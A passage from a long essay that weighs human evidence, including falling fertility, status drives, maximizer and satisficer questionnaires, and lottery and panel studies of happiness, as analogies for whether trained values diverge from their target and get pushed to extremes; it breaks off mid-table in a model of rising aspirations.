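Strong drugs addict a minority of the people who try them, but the most common example in the dispute over AI involves whole populations. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet they had fewer children once they grew richer and had reliable contraception. This decline is a central example in the worrying account of training.

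Selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of an individual's gene variants that reach later generations, including copies carried by relatives. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes how people would behave if they cared only about this. They would have sex only to conceive, and a grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, then end her life. Nobody lives like that, and nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

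### How far births have fallen

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if a single year's birth rates applied throughout her childbearing years. The world figure was about 5 in 1950. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Without migration, a rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace its population, and countries where more children die young need slightly more.

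Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that global fertility has probably just fallen below replacement. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives their estimate for 2026 as 2.19 at most, against a worldwide replacement rate of 2.20 and a UN figure of 2.23. A margin of 0.01 is too small to be certain, especially since civil registers capture only about 77% of births, according to *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025). The downward direction is much clearer, because 219 of the 236 countries and territories that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick studied have their own downward trend, and none of those trends is levelling off.

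| Place | Children per woman | Year |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.80 | 2025 |
| Singapore | 0.87 | 2025 |
| Thailand | 0.87 | 2025 |
| Colombia | 1.01 | 2025 |
| Iran | 1.35 | 2025 |
| Tunisia | 1.45 | 2024 |
| Mexico | 1.51 | 2025 |
| World | 2.19 to 2.25 | 2024 to 2026 |

If South Korea's fertility rate stayed at 0.80, every 100 people of parental age would have about 38 children and 15 grandchildren. The rate has risen from 0.72 in 2023 (The Star, *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*, 2026), but part of the rise may come from couples who postponed marriage during the pandemic.

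Postponing births temporarily lowers the yearly fertility rate. If every woman has two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year each year, some births shift into the next year and the yearly rate drops to about 1.8. It recovers when the delay stops. Counting the children women have had by the end of their childbearing years avoids this problem. On that measure, Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that fertility has not rebounded in countries where it fell low, so delay cannot explain the whole fall.

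### Richer countries and richer men

The pattern of births falling as wealth rises fits the long run of history better than the present. The highest fertility rates are still in poor countries, mostly in Africa. But fertility fell in every income group of countries between 2000 and 2025, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), and Thailand now has the same rate as Singapore, which is several times richer. Mexico's income per head is about 28% of the American level, yet its fertility rate is below the 1.57 of non-Hispanic white women in the United States, according to a report on *Terra Incognita* by the Russian news site Pskovskaya Lenta Novostei.

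Within countries, the link between social position and family size has reversed at least once. Vogl (2015) analysed surveys from 40 developing countries and found that better-off families once had more children than poorer ones, but came to have fewer as fertility fell. The link may now be reversing again. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility is concentrated among poorer and less educated women, and they expect richer and better-educated people to have the larger families in future.

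Among men in some countries this has already happened. Martin Kolk added up the working-life incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 and found that men with more income had more children in every cohort. Among women the relationship was negative in the earliest cohorts and became positive in later ones. The same traits could raise men's incomes and make them attractive as partners, but a study of Swedish lottery players by David Cesarini and colleagues comes closer to an experiment. Men who won large sums were more likely to marry and had more children. The researchers found no clear effect on births among women who won.

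So money does not by itself make people stop wanting children. The Swedish results are also relevant to restraint. A wealthy man who loves children could afford to raise ten or twenty, but he typically has two or three, so the wish for children seems to be satiable for most people.

### Whether people have the children they want

Births could fall because people want fewer children or because something prevents them from having the children they want, but only the first is a change in values. The UN's population agency, UNFPA, surveyed 14,000 adults in 14 countries, and its *State of World Population 2025* (2025) reports that they most often wanted two children. About 11% of adults of reproductive age expected to have fewer children than they wanted, and 7% expected to have more.

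News coverage focused on the 11%. Population Connection's *The “real fertility crisis”?* criticizes this coverage for neglecting unintended pregnancy, which about a third of those surveyed had experienced. The people who expect fewer children than they want are also largely offset by those who expect more. If everyone in both groups misses their wish by one child, the average shortfall is 0.04 children per person, which is tiny compared with the fall from 5 children to a little over 2. But the survey measured expectations, and people may lower their wishes to match what they think they can manage. The 14-country average can also hide large gaps in individual countries. If South Koreans want anything close to two children, circumstances are preventing more than half of the births they would like.

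Korean births depend heavily on marriage, because few Koreans have children outside it. Marriages rose by 14.8% in 2024 and 8.1% in 2025, and an official named this as the biggest reason for the recovery in births, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026). But people are still starting late. According to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), the average age of Korean women giving birth in 2025 was 33.8. That leaves little time for a second or third child. Some people partner late because of circumstances, such as not being able to find a partner or a flat, while others do so partly because of their values, such as preferring to finish a degree first.

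Cost is more clearly a circumstance. People in the UNFPA survey mentioned economic barriers more often than any other obstacle, at 39% (UN News, 2025). IDEES attributes low fertility in southern Europe largely to unemployment, insecure contracts for the young and expensive housing. But governments that try to lower the cost of children have had limited success. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, and that its fertility fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. Incentives may have prevented a steeper fall, and they don't cover everything a parent gives up.

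*Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* rejects explanations based on short-term changes in income or prices. It attributes the fall in fertility to "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood now ranks lower among the things adults want from life, partly because of norms and economic opportunities. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick also settle on preferences and norms, though more because other explanations fail than because the evidence for this one is good. They conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy.

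Small changes in behaviour are enough to lower fertility substantially, because people have children in whole numbers. Suppose that among ten women, one has no children, two have one, five have two and two have three. They have 18 children, or 1.8 each. If the two women with three children had two instead, one of the women with two had none, and another had one, the total would be 13. Fertility would fall from 1.8 to 1.3, with four of the ten women choosing differently.

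Contraception is a change in circumstances, but its use shows what people value, because those who had it kept having sex and had fewer children. Modern methods mostly made this easier, since French couples were already limiting their families in the late eighteenth century, long before those methods existed.

Low birth rates support the claim that natural selection failed to make reproduction people's overriding goal, even if economic causes explain South Korea's entire shortfall in births. A person who cared above all about leaving descendants would not let high rents stop her, because much poorer people have raised far larger families in far worse housing. Costs reduce births only because people weigh children against other things they want.

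### The drives that carried over

Selection might still have succeeded at something less ambitious, giving people a drive for status. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argues that people still pursue status with all their intelligence, sometimes over decades, in careers that didn't exist in the ancestral environment. The signs of status vary enormously, from military success to a scientist's citation count, so the drive can't be a simple response to a fixed set of sights and sounds. Tyre contrasts it with men's sexual preferences, which do respond to such cues, so a man doesn't find a woman less attractive when he learns she is infertile.

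Tyre later called the post badly written and restated a narrower claim. He had once believed that natural selection could give people only desires closely tied to the senses, such as a taste for sugar, and so could not have given them an abstract goal like genetic fitness. The desire for status looks like a counterexample to that belief. He adds that evolution still failed to align people with genetic fitness, and that his argument doesn't show that aligning AI is easy.

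The replies include a version of the circularity objection, that "human status" may be just the name for whatever humans turned out to seek. One commenter had learned that grooming marks status in some primates, but noticed no new wish to be groomed. Byrnes suggests that the drive begins as a reward for other people's approval in person, then spreads to similar situations such as internet forums. He doubts that this process would work for an abstraction like genetic fitness. He also expects that people who became addicted to flattering digital friends would get the reward without gaining status in the usual sense.

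The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, extends Tyre's question to seven goals from a 2010 list by psychologists, and scores out of 10 how strongly modern people still pursue each one. The scores are 9.5 for physical needs, 9 for safety, 6 for friends and family, 10 for status, 8 for finding a partner, 8 for keeping one, and 7 for parenting, with an average of 8.2. Dynomight writes, "I made up some numbers", so the average is only one person's impression.

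The reasoning behind the scores is more useful. Selection favoured these goals only because they produced descendants. Dynomight therefore treats a goal's survival as evidence of success, but allows that a goal that faded might never have mattered much. To avoid picking goals because people are already known to pursue them, such as watching short videos, dynomight includes only goals that clearly helped people reproduce in the past. This restriction is sensible, but the average score will still tend to be high, because the method counts surviving goals fully and can discount those that faded.

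The parenting score seems inconsistent with the birth figures, but dynomight defends it by pointing out how deliberately people have children. They freeze eggs, go through difficult fertility treatment and adopt at great expense. Adoption is the most revealing example, because people who adopt want a child to care for even though raising an unrelated child does almost nothing to pass on their genes. One of dynomight's readers adds that most people would happily eat a calorie-free sweet but would be horrified by a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child.

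Success at intermediate goals such as prestige can also reduce the number of children people have. Working for prestige once helped people have more surviving children, but Vogl's results show that the link between high standing and family size reversed in many countries as fertility fell. An ambitious lawyer who postpones children until she makes partner is acting on an evolved drive for prestige that remains intact, and the strength of that drive is part of the reason she has one child instead of three.

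### A thousand children

Dynomight draws two opposite conclusions. The favourable one is that people could have stopped having babies altogether once they invented birth control, but they didn't. The unfavourable one is that selection failed because it produced drives toward smaller goals that serve reproduction, and none of these drives leads people to the best reproductive strategy now available. A man who wanted the most descendants would ignore friends, work and marriage and donate sperm to as many women as he could. A Dutch donor may have about 1,000 biological children, but almost no one imitates him.

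The number stops there partly because of the law. In 2023 a court in The Hague banned him from donating to any more prospective parents, after finding that he had fathered at least 550 children and misled parents about it. But the ban can't explain the lack of imitators, since many men could donate more than they do without breaking any rule but don't want to. A few powerful men are exceptions. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, says he has more than 100 biological children, most of them through donation.

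The worrying reading depends on two claims that people in this dispute tend to conflate. The first is that learned or evolved values differ from the target of the process that produced them, and the second is that a capable mind pushes those values to an extreme. Low fertility is good evidence for the first claim but no evidence for the second, because people who have fewer children spend the time and money on a mixture of work, friends, travel and the children they do have.

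The lack of imitators doesn't support the reassuring reading either. Few men want a thousand descendants they don't know, so they aren't holding back from something they value. The wealthy Swedish fathers are better evidence, because they want children, can afford many more, and stop. But even a rich father has limited time, and a mind that could raise a thousand children attentively would not have that limit.

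### Selection on the wish for children

Natural selection has not stopped, and low fertility may have given it more genetic variation in family size to act on. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that the heritability of family size (the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences) was close to zero before birth rates fell, and is usually between 0.2 and 0.4 in countries where they have fallen. A woman who could not limit her family would have many children whether or not she was especially fond of babies. Once she can choose, an inherited fondness for babies affects how many she has.

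Their model rests on a simple fact, which is that large families contribute more of the next generation. The ten women above had 1.8 children each on average, but 6 of the 18 children grew up in families of three, and the average child came from a family of 2.2. If part of the difference in family size is genetic, those children will tend to want slightly larger families too. In symbols, let *f* be average fertility, *θ* the family size of the average child, and *h*² heritability. The change over one generation is then

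*h*² × (*θ* − *f*).

With *h*² at 0.3, the ten women's daughters would have about 0.13 more children each. Collins and Page assume that family sizes vary more than they do among these ten women, following a Poisson distribution, for which *θ* is always one more than *f*. Fertility then rises by 0.3 per generation wherever it starts. South Korea's fertility would take more than four generations, about 130 years, to return from 0.80 to 2.1. Families in rich countries tend to cluster around two children, so the real rise would probably be slower.

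The model projects a world fertility rate of 2.21 and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion without selection. It gives a less than 5% chance that world population stabilizes this century. Births have since fallen faster than forecasters expected. Between its 2015 and 2024 editions, the UN cut its population projection for 2100 from 11.2 to 10.2 billion, almost as much as selection adds in the model by that year. In 2024 the UN estimated an 80% chance that world population will peak before 2100.

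Parents also pass on desires by teaching them, and dynomight thinks families and communities instil much of the remaining desire for children. The Amish, a farming Christian group in North America, have about six children per couple and keep roughly 85% of them in the church, so their numbers double about every twenty years. But a group with high fertility can still shrink if too many children leave and outsiders don't replace them. If women have three children each, about 1.5 of them daughters, and only 60% of those daughters keep the group's ways, each woman leaves 0.9 successors on average.

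Over a long enough period, selection could produce people obsessed with outbreeding one another, which Yudkowsky says people are not. He mentions *The Mote in God's Eye*, a science-fiction novel about a species that became this way after very long selection. If the donor's inclination is heritable, his genes have a huge advantage. For now, though, selection is weak compared with other influences on fertility. In Collins and Page's model it adds at most about 0.3 children per woman in a generation, whereas in *Terra Incognita* the average country's own trend has been a fall of 0.062 children per woman a year, or nearly 1.9 in thirty years.

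## Questionnaire studies of people who seek the best and people who settle

Swedish men who could afford ten children usually stop at two or three. Psychologists have studied similar stopping in smaller choices, such as jobs, clothes and television channels, mostly by asking people how they choose. Their questionnaires developed from Herbert Simon's theory of search, which explains why a sensible person would settle for less than the best.

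### Why stopping early can be the better policy

Economists traditionally imagined a chooser who knows every option, can value every outcome and works out which option scores highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people do this in any complicated situation. He suggested that they satisfice instead, examining options one at a time until one is good enough. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without checking for another. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves of a chess game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for a clearly good move in two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

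He also allowed for several thresholds at once. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige but have no common scale for them. They can instead require enough of each. This guards against lopsided results, as the teacher's second habit did at the school.

A second paper by Simon, from 1956, dealt with the environment in which an organism searches. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts this environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. Simon imagined a simple organism that wanders until it sees food. If food is common enough, the organism survives without finding the best route to it. It can also meet several needs in turn without a formula for trading one against another.

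A tenant looking for a flat can do better by taking the first one that is good enough than by viewing them all. Suppose there are 30 flats on the market, and she would score each one between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Each viewing takes time and bus fares worth 2 points to her. If she sees all 30, the best will score about 97 on average, but the viewings will use up 60 points, which leaves 37. If she takes the first flat that scores at least 80, she will view about five and get one worth about 90, which leaves 80 after subtracting 10 for the viewings.

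The best threshold is 80 because at that point another viewing adds, on average, only as much as it takes away. If she already has a flat worth 80, the next one has a one in five chance of being better, and a better one would be worth 10 points more on average. The expected gain is therefore 2 points, the same as the 2 points deducted for each viewing. Simon reached an equivalent rule for someone selling a house, who should accept any offer that beats what they could expect by waiting. He noted that applying this rule requires almost complete knowledge of future offers, and he expected real sellers to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in.

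| Cost of each viewing | Best threshold | Flats viewed, on average | Points left, using the threshold | Points left, seeing all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 80 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 82 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 23 | 96 | 96 |

As viewings get easier, the best threshold for accepting a flat rises, until the tenant sees most of the flats anyway. So if people settle because searching is hard, a mind that could search easily would settle much less. A tenant with a satiable preference, who wanted only somewhere dry and quiet, would stop at the same point however easy viewings were.

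### The Maximization Scale

Simon thought everyone satisfices. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, proposed instead that some people try to get the best while others settle, and they wrote a questionnaire to tell them apart. It has 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). They describe, for example, flicking through television channels, looking out for a better job even when satisfied, struggling to choose a video to rent, writing several drafts of a letter, and never settling for second best. Five more statements measure regret.

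The researchers gave the questionnaire to 1,747 people in seven groups. Four groups were psychology students at Swarthmore College, the University of California, Riverside, and the University of British Columbia. The others were 752 health workers at a one-day seminar, 220 people at a train station and 120 people waiting to hear whether they would serve on a jury. Average ratings ran from 1.15 to 6.62, with a mean of 3.88, so people fall along a range rather than into two camps.

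People with higher scores reported more regret (a correlation of 0.52), more depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). Only the 100 Riverside students were asked about life satisfaction. Its correlation with their scores was −0.27, so the scores account for about 7% of the differences in their life satisfaction.

Schwartz and colleagues think regret partly explains why maximizers are less happy. A satisficer who has found something good enough can ignore new options, but each new option gives a maximizer another reason to wonder whether she chose wrongly. When the researchers controlled for regret, the link between maximizing and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08. They warn that these figures can't establish cause and effect, because they measured regret but did not manipulate it. High standards alone did not go with unhappiness, since the people at the station who demanded perfection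 of themselves were no less happy than the others.

### Higher salaries, lower spirits

*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) tested whether a questionnaire about television and shopping is relevant to important decisions. The researchers followed students from 11 American colleges and universities through their search for a first job. In November 2001, 548 students responded to 11 of the questionnaire's statements. The researchers contacted them again in February and May, as they applied for jobs and accepted offers.

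The half of the students with higher maximizing scores got jobs paying an average of $44,515 a year, 20% more than the other half's $37,085. The link between maximizing and salary remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, subject, grades and university rank. Yet the maximizers rated their satisfaction with the job they had accepted at 7.0 out of 9, compared with 7.6 for the satisficers. The maximizers were also more stressed, worried and pessimistic throughout the search, and they fantasized more about jobs they weren't pursuing.

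The salary analysis includes only roughly 120 students, because many dropped out or had not yet accepted a job. The maximizers already felt worse in November, before most of the search had happened, so some of them may have been gloomier people to begin with. Iyengar and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the results, because dissatisfaction was still linked to fantasizing about other jobs and to wishing for more options after they adjusted for the students' mood in November. The students rated their satisfaction before starting work, so the ratings measure how they felt about an offer, not a job.

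*Maximizers versus satisficers* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2007) suggests another explanation. Salary is easy to compare, so someone seeking the best job may concentrate on it and neglect other things that make a job satisfying. That would be a mild human version of the school that maximized recorded test scores. But nobody measured the students' working conditions, colleagues or prospects, so this explanation can't be tested with the data.

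### What the questions measure

Critics soon asked whether the unhappiness came from wanting the best or from the wording of the questionnaire. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, pointed out that several of the 13 statements have little to do with wanting the best, such as those about fantasizing about a different life and finding it hard to write to a friend. They wrote a nine-statement scale focused on seeking the best option, keeping three of the original statements and adding others such as "I never settle", and gave both scales to 191 students.

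| Correlation with | Original scale | Scale by Diab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Past effort to find the best option | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The last row comes from asking students what they had done when they chose a college, a car or a flat. The new scale predicts their answers better than the original does, but a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Both measures also depend on what people say about themselves.

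By 2016, researchers had published 11 scales of maximizing. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) reviewed them and concluded that researchers had confused several different things. Maximizing itself consists of the goal of getting the best and the strategy of searching through alternatives and comparing them. Regret and difficulty in deciding are causes or results of maximizing, so a scale that includes them can't be used to test whether maximizing produces them. High standards are also different from wanting the best, because a satisficer can have very high standards and still stop at the first option that meets them.

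Schwartz helped create the original scale, so his agreement that it mixes these things gives us some reason to believe it does. The two groups of researchers in this table measured the parts separately.

| What the questions ask about | Nenkov and colleagues, 2008 | Turner and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| High standards | No link with happiness or life satisfaction | Left out |
| Searching through alternatives | Lower life satisfaction | No link with happiness |
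| Difficulty in deciding | Lower life satisfaction, more depression | Less happiness |

In both studies, people who had more difficulty deciding tended to be less happy. High standards were not linked to unhappiness in the one study that measured them, and the evidence is mixed on whether searching widely is. Cheek and Schwartz predict that people suffer most when they want the best, search widely, and can't find it. They also describe one of the few experiments that test cause and effect, in which Jingjing Ma and Neal Roese put people into a maximizing frame of mind. These people felt more regret and dissatisfaction, and were more likely to return or switch what they had chosen.

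### Divorces, bounced cheques and nights in jail

Students looking for their first job are an unusual group, but Parker and colleagues studied 360 adults from the Pittsburgh area, nearly half of them recruited through social service organisations in poorer parts of the city. The participants answered the original 13 statements and reported which of 41 bad events had happened to them, from ruining clothes in the laundry to divorce, foreclosure and a night in jail. Rarer events counted for more. In most cases, people got credit for avoiding an event only if they could have experienced it, so those who had never had a driving licence got no credit for not losing one.

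People who described themselves as maximizers reported worse outcomes. They also did slightly worse on tests of decision-making skill, such as applying a stated rule correctly or ignoring money already spent. They were more likely to put off decisions and, to the researchers' surprise, to make them on the spur of the moment.

Parker and colleagues say that controlling for other decision-making styles, skill and background largely leaves the link between maximizing and bad outcomes unchanged. But according to one of their footnotes, the link weakens by about half, from −0.25 when maximizing is the only factor in the calculation to −0.12 when the other variables are included. It is also unclear whether maximizing leads to bad outcomes or results from them. People in poorer areas and people with less education scored higher on the scale, and a run of misfortune might make someone try harder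 to get the best.

These results seem to conflict with the students' higher salaries. Cheek and Schwartz mention a possible explanation from a 2010 paper by Evan Polman, that maximizers try more things and so get more good and bad outcomes, just as someone who applies for more jobs gets more offers and more rejections. But in the student study, maximizers did not receive significantly more interviews or offers. A simpler possibility is that the scale measures different things in the two groups, perhaps ambition in students who use the careers office and frustration in adults whose lives are harder.

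### Effort in ordinary choices

A single score also hides how much one person varies across situations. Someone who strongly agrees with six of the original statements and strongly disagrees with the other seven averages 3.8, almost exactly the sample mean, even though she searches hard for the best in about half of the situations and settles quickly in the rest. Such people are probably common. The scale's internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to different statements are related, was 0.71. With 13 statements, that implies an average correlation of only about 0.16 between any two of them, so whether someone flicks through every television channel is a weak predictor of whether they struggle to buy clothes.

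The weak agreement between answers could also reflect badly chosen statements. Nearly all the scales assume that a maximizer maximizes in most areas of life, though one of the 11, by Alan Mikkelson and Perry Pauley, deals only with romantic relationships. Iyengar and colleagues allow that maximizing may be a set of habits that people learn for some decisions and not others. Cheek and Schwartz list this possibility as a question for future research.

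This variation limits how far the scale can support the worrying reading. If some people were maximizers in general, researchers could check whether those people's values go to extremes, but no such group exists if maximizing is a habit tied to particular kinds of choice. High scores also don't indicate a taste for grotesque outcomes. Landlords, employers and clothes shops design their options for ordinary people, so someone who examines them all ends up with a good flat, a well-paid job or a nice coat. She also judges each option by everything she cares about, so thoroughness alone would not lead her to an extreme instantiation of her values.

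Low scores are also weak evidence for the reassuring reading. Diab and colleagues quote Simon's 1958 remark that people generally satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". If that is the reason, settling reflects limited ability and is little evidence about values. In the example above, the tenant who stops at a flat worth 80 would gladly take one worth 99 if an agent handed her the keys. The questionnaires measure how hard people look, so a person who stops because looking is tiresome gives the same answers as one who has all she wants. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to offer people the best option without any searching, then keep improving it to see whether they ever refuse.

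Simon came a little closer to studying extreme options in a footnote to his 1955 paper. He gave some students and friends a business problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could calculate. They disliked that choice and were extremely reluctant to keep to the given options, so they tried to invent safer ones. Simon called this crude empiricism and didn't say how many people he asked. Their reluctance may have been about the risk of ruin rather than the size of the profit.

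## Panel and lottery studies of satisfaction and rising aspirations

A lottery win gives people more money without any searching, which is close to the test that the questionnaires lack. If winners' idea of enough stayed the same, a large prize could satisfy them permanently. Psychologists have long suspected that people's idea of enough rises with what they have, which would explain hedonic adaptation.

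In *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, Brickman and Campbell (1971) compared feelings to the sense of smell, which soon stops registering a constant odour. They thought people judge a salary against what they earned before and what similar people earn, so a raise soon feels normal and disappoints anyone whose colleagues earn still more. They called this the hedonic treadmill, but their essay contained no new data on happiness. Luhmann and Intelisano, in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, quote Brickman and Campbell's conclusion that pleasure as a goal is "an ever-receding illusion", unless a person gives up evaluating things altogether.

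In 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published interviews with 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 22 people from the same areas found through the phone book, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also reported less pleasure than the comparison group from everyday events such as talking with a friend.

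These results don't show that fortune and disaster soon stop mattering, though many readers concluded that they do. Diener, Lucas and Scollon, in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, calculated that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would consider a large gap. The winners' result is imprecise. Given the size of the prizes and the margin of error, it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.4 to a rise of about 0.7 standard deviations. The original researchers also questioned people only once, so they could not observe anyone adapting.

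### Following the same people for years

Panel studies interview the same people every year, so they record how satisfied people were before a life event as well as after it. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, used 15 years of interviews with more than 24,000 Germans to study changes in marital status. On average, people's satisfaction changed and then moved back towards its earlier level, but those who reacted strongly at first were still far from their earlier level years later.

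Clark, Diener and colleagues later analyzed 20 years of German interviews and reached somewhat different conclusions about which changes last.

| Event | Studies reviewed by Diener and colleagues | Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Short-lived rise | Consistent with full adaptation |
| Death of a spouse | Nearly full recovery after about 8 years | Consistent with full adaptation |
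| Divorce | Lasting change | Consistent with full adaptation |
| Layoff | Lasting change | Consistent with full adaptation |
| Unemployment | Treated together with layoff | Little adaptation among men |
| Severe disability | Large drop, very little recovery | Not examined |

Part of the disagreement comes from which starting point researchers use. Clark and colleagues found that satisfaction often begins to change before the event. A couple heading for divorce may be miserable for two years beforehand, and a researcher who treats the last year of the marriage as normal will conclude that they recovered quickly. A result described as "consistent with full adaptation" means only that the data couldn't rule out full adaptation.

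The disability result is the hardest to reconcile with the treadmill. Lucas followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those certified as completely disabled ended up 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before. Long-term satisfaction also shifts for reasons that studies of single events don't capture. In a 17-year study of Germans, satisfaction changed significantly between the first five years and the last five for 24% of the sample, and by about two standard deviations or more for 9%.

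*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight events, from childbirth to retirement. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on how people judged their lives than on how they felt from day to day. A person can therefore stop feeling happier from a gain and still judge life to be better because of it.

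### Swedish lottery players

People who marry or lose their jobs differ from those who don't, and panel studies can only partly correct for this. A lottery assigns money by chance among people with the same odds. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, used Swedish lottery records to find such people and surveyed them in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draw.

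One lottery, Kombi, sells monthly subscriptions and gives its proceeds to the Social Democratic Party. For each Kombi player who had won at least a million kronor (about $145,000), the researchers randomly picked four players who had not won a large prize in that month's draw. All four matched the winner in sex, year of birth and number of tickets.

The other lottery, Triss, is a scratch-card game in which some cards send the buyer to a television show, where a second draw decides the size of the prize. Some win a lump sum of $7,000 to $700,000, and others a monthly income of $1,400 to $7,000 for 10 to 50 years. The researchers had no records of Triss players who won nothing, so they compared winners of large and small prizes, and only when both had won the same type of prize in the same year from the same set of possible prizes.

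This produced 4,840 cases, of which 3,362 (69%) responded, and the researchers found no sign that winning more made people more or less likely to respond. The responses included 747 from Kombi players in the comparison group, and the respondents' prizes came to $277 million after tax. The invitation didn't mention lotteries, so people weren't prompted to think about their winnings as they answered. The researchers published their analysis plan before they received any answers, which kept them from choosing a method that gave the result they wanted.

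| Measure | Effect of winning $100,000, in standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.016 | No |
| Mental health | 0.013 | No |

The effect on life satisfaction is small, at about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that $100,000 does about as much for well-being in the long run as cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a person's daily commute. But the effect on life satisfaction showed no sign of fading, and was still 0.058 among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. Only the effect on satisfaction with finances shrank with time.

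Earlier lottery studies had reported far larger benefits. One British study of 137 winners, whose average prize was under $9,000, implies that $100,000 would improve mental health by almost three standard deviations. Lindqvist and colleagues blame small samples, because when the true effect is small, a small study can reach statistical significance only by greatly overestimating it. But when they converted the 1978 study's estimate for happiness to the same units as their own, they got 0.014, almost identical to theirs.

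The Swedish study rules out complete adaptation over a decade or more. It can't show whether winners had an early burst of satisfaction that faded, because nobody answered the survey within five years of winning. It also provides little evidence about very great wealth, because only eight of the prizes exceeded $1 million. The median household in the sample could expect about $1.37 million in income over the rest of the winner's life, so a $400,000 prize was a generous supplement but did not remove the ordinary limits on what people could do.

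### The dispute over income and happiness

If happiness stopped rising at some income, the desire for money might be satiable, at least for people who want money in order to feel good. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that, in a large survey of Americans, daily emotional well-being rose with income but levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. People's ratings of their lives also rose with income, with no sign of levelling off. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people at random moments how they felt, reported that their emotional well-being did not level off either.

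Killingsworth found that happiness rises in proportion to the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. In this pattern, happiness keeps rising with income, but each equal gain takes twice as much extra income as the one before.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a third party. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 20% of people. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this group's happiness stopped rising at an income of about $100,000, while the happiest group's rose faster above that point. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people already gave the cheerful answers, so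 the questions couldn't register further improvement and mainly detected changes among unhappy people. More money may not relieve some kinds of unhappiness, such as grief.

The differences are small in any case. Typical happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Killingsworth's participants had also chosen to take part. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* lists several studies of daily mood in the United States and Germany that found no relation to income. Comparing richer people with poorer ones may also exaggerate the effect of money. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted lottery prizes into yearly incomes, the effect on happiness was only about a third as large as the difference between people with higher and lower incomes, though for life satisfaction the two were similar.

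The evidence no longer supports a general income level above which more money stops adding to people's satisfaction. It fits satisfaction rising with the logarithm of income, so that each extra dollar adds less. This resembles the bounded agent's want for resources, except that logarithmic satisfaction has no upper limit.

### How the same adaptation can end a pursuit or prolong it

Let *x*(*t*) be what a person has at time *t*, and *a*(*t*) her aspiration level. Her satisfaction is the difference, *x* − *a*. In each period, her aspiration level moves a fraction *k* of the way towards what she has:

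*a*(*t*+1) = *a*(*t*) + *k*(*x*(*t*) − *a*(*t*)).

Suppose *k* is 0.5, and two people each have 100 and aspire to 100. Both then gain 10. One accepts that the satisfaction will fade, while the other wants to stay as satisfied as she was on the first day.

| Period | Accepts the fading: has | Satisfaction | Chases the feeling: has | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
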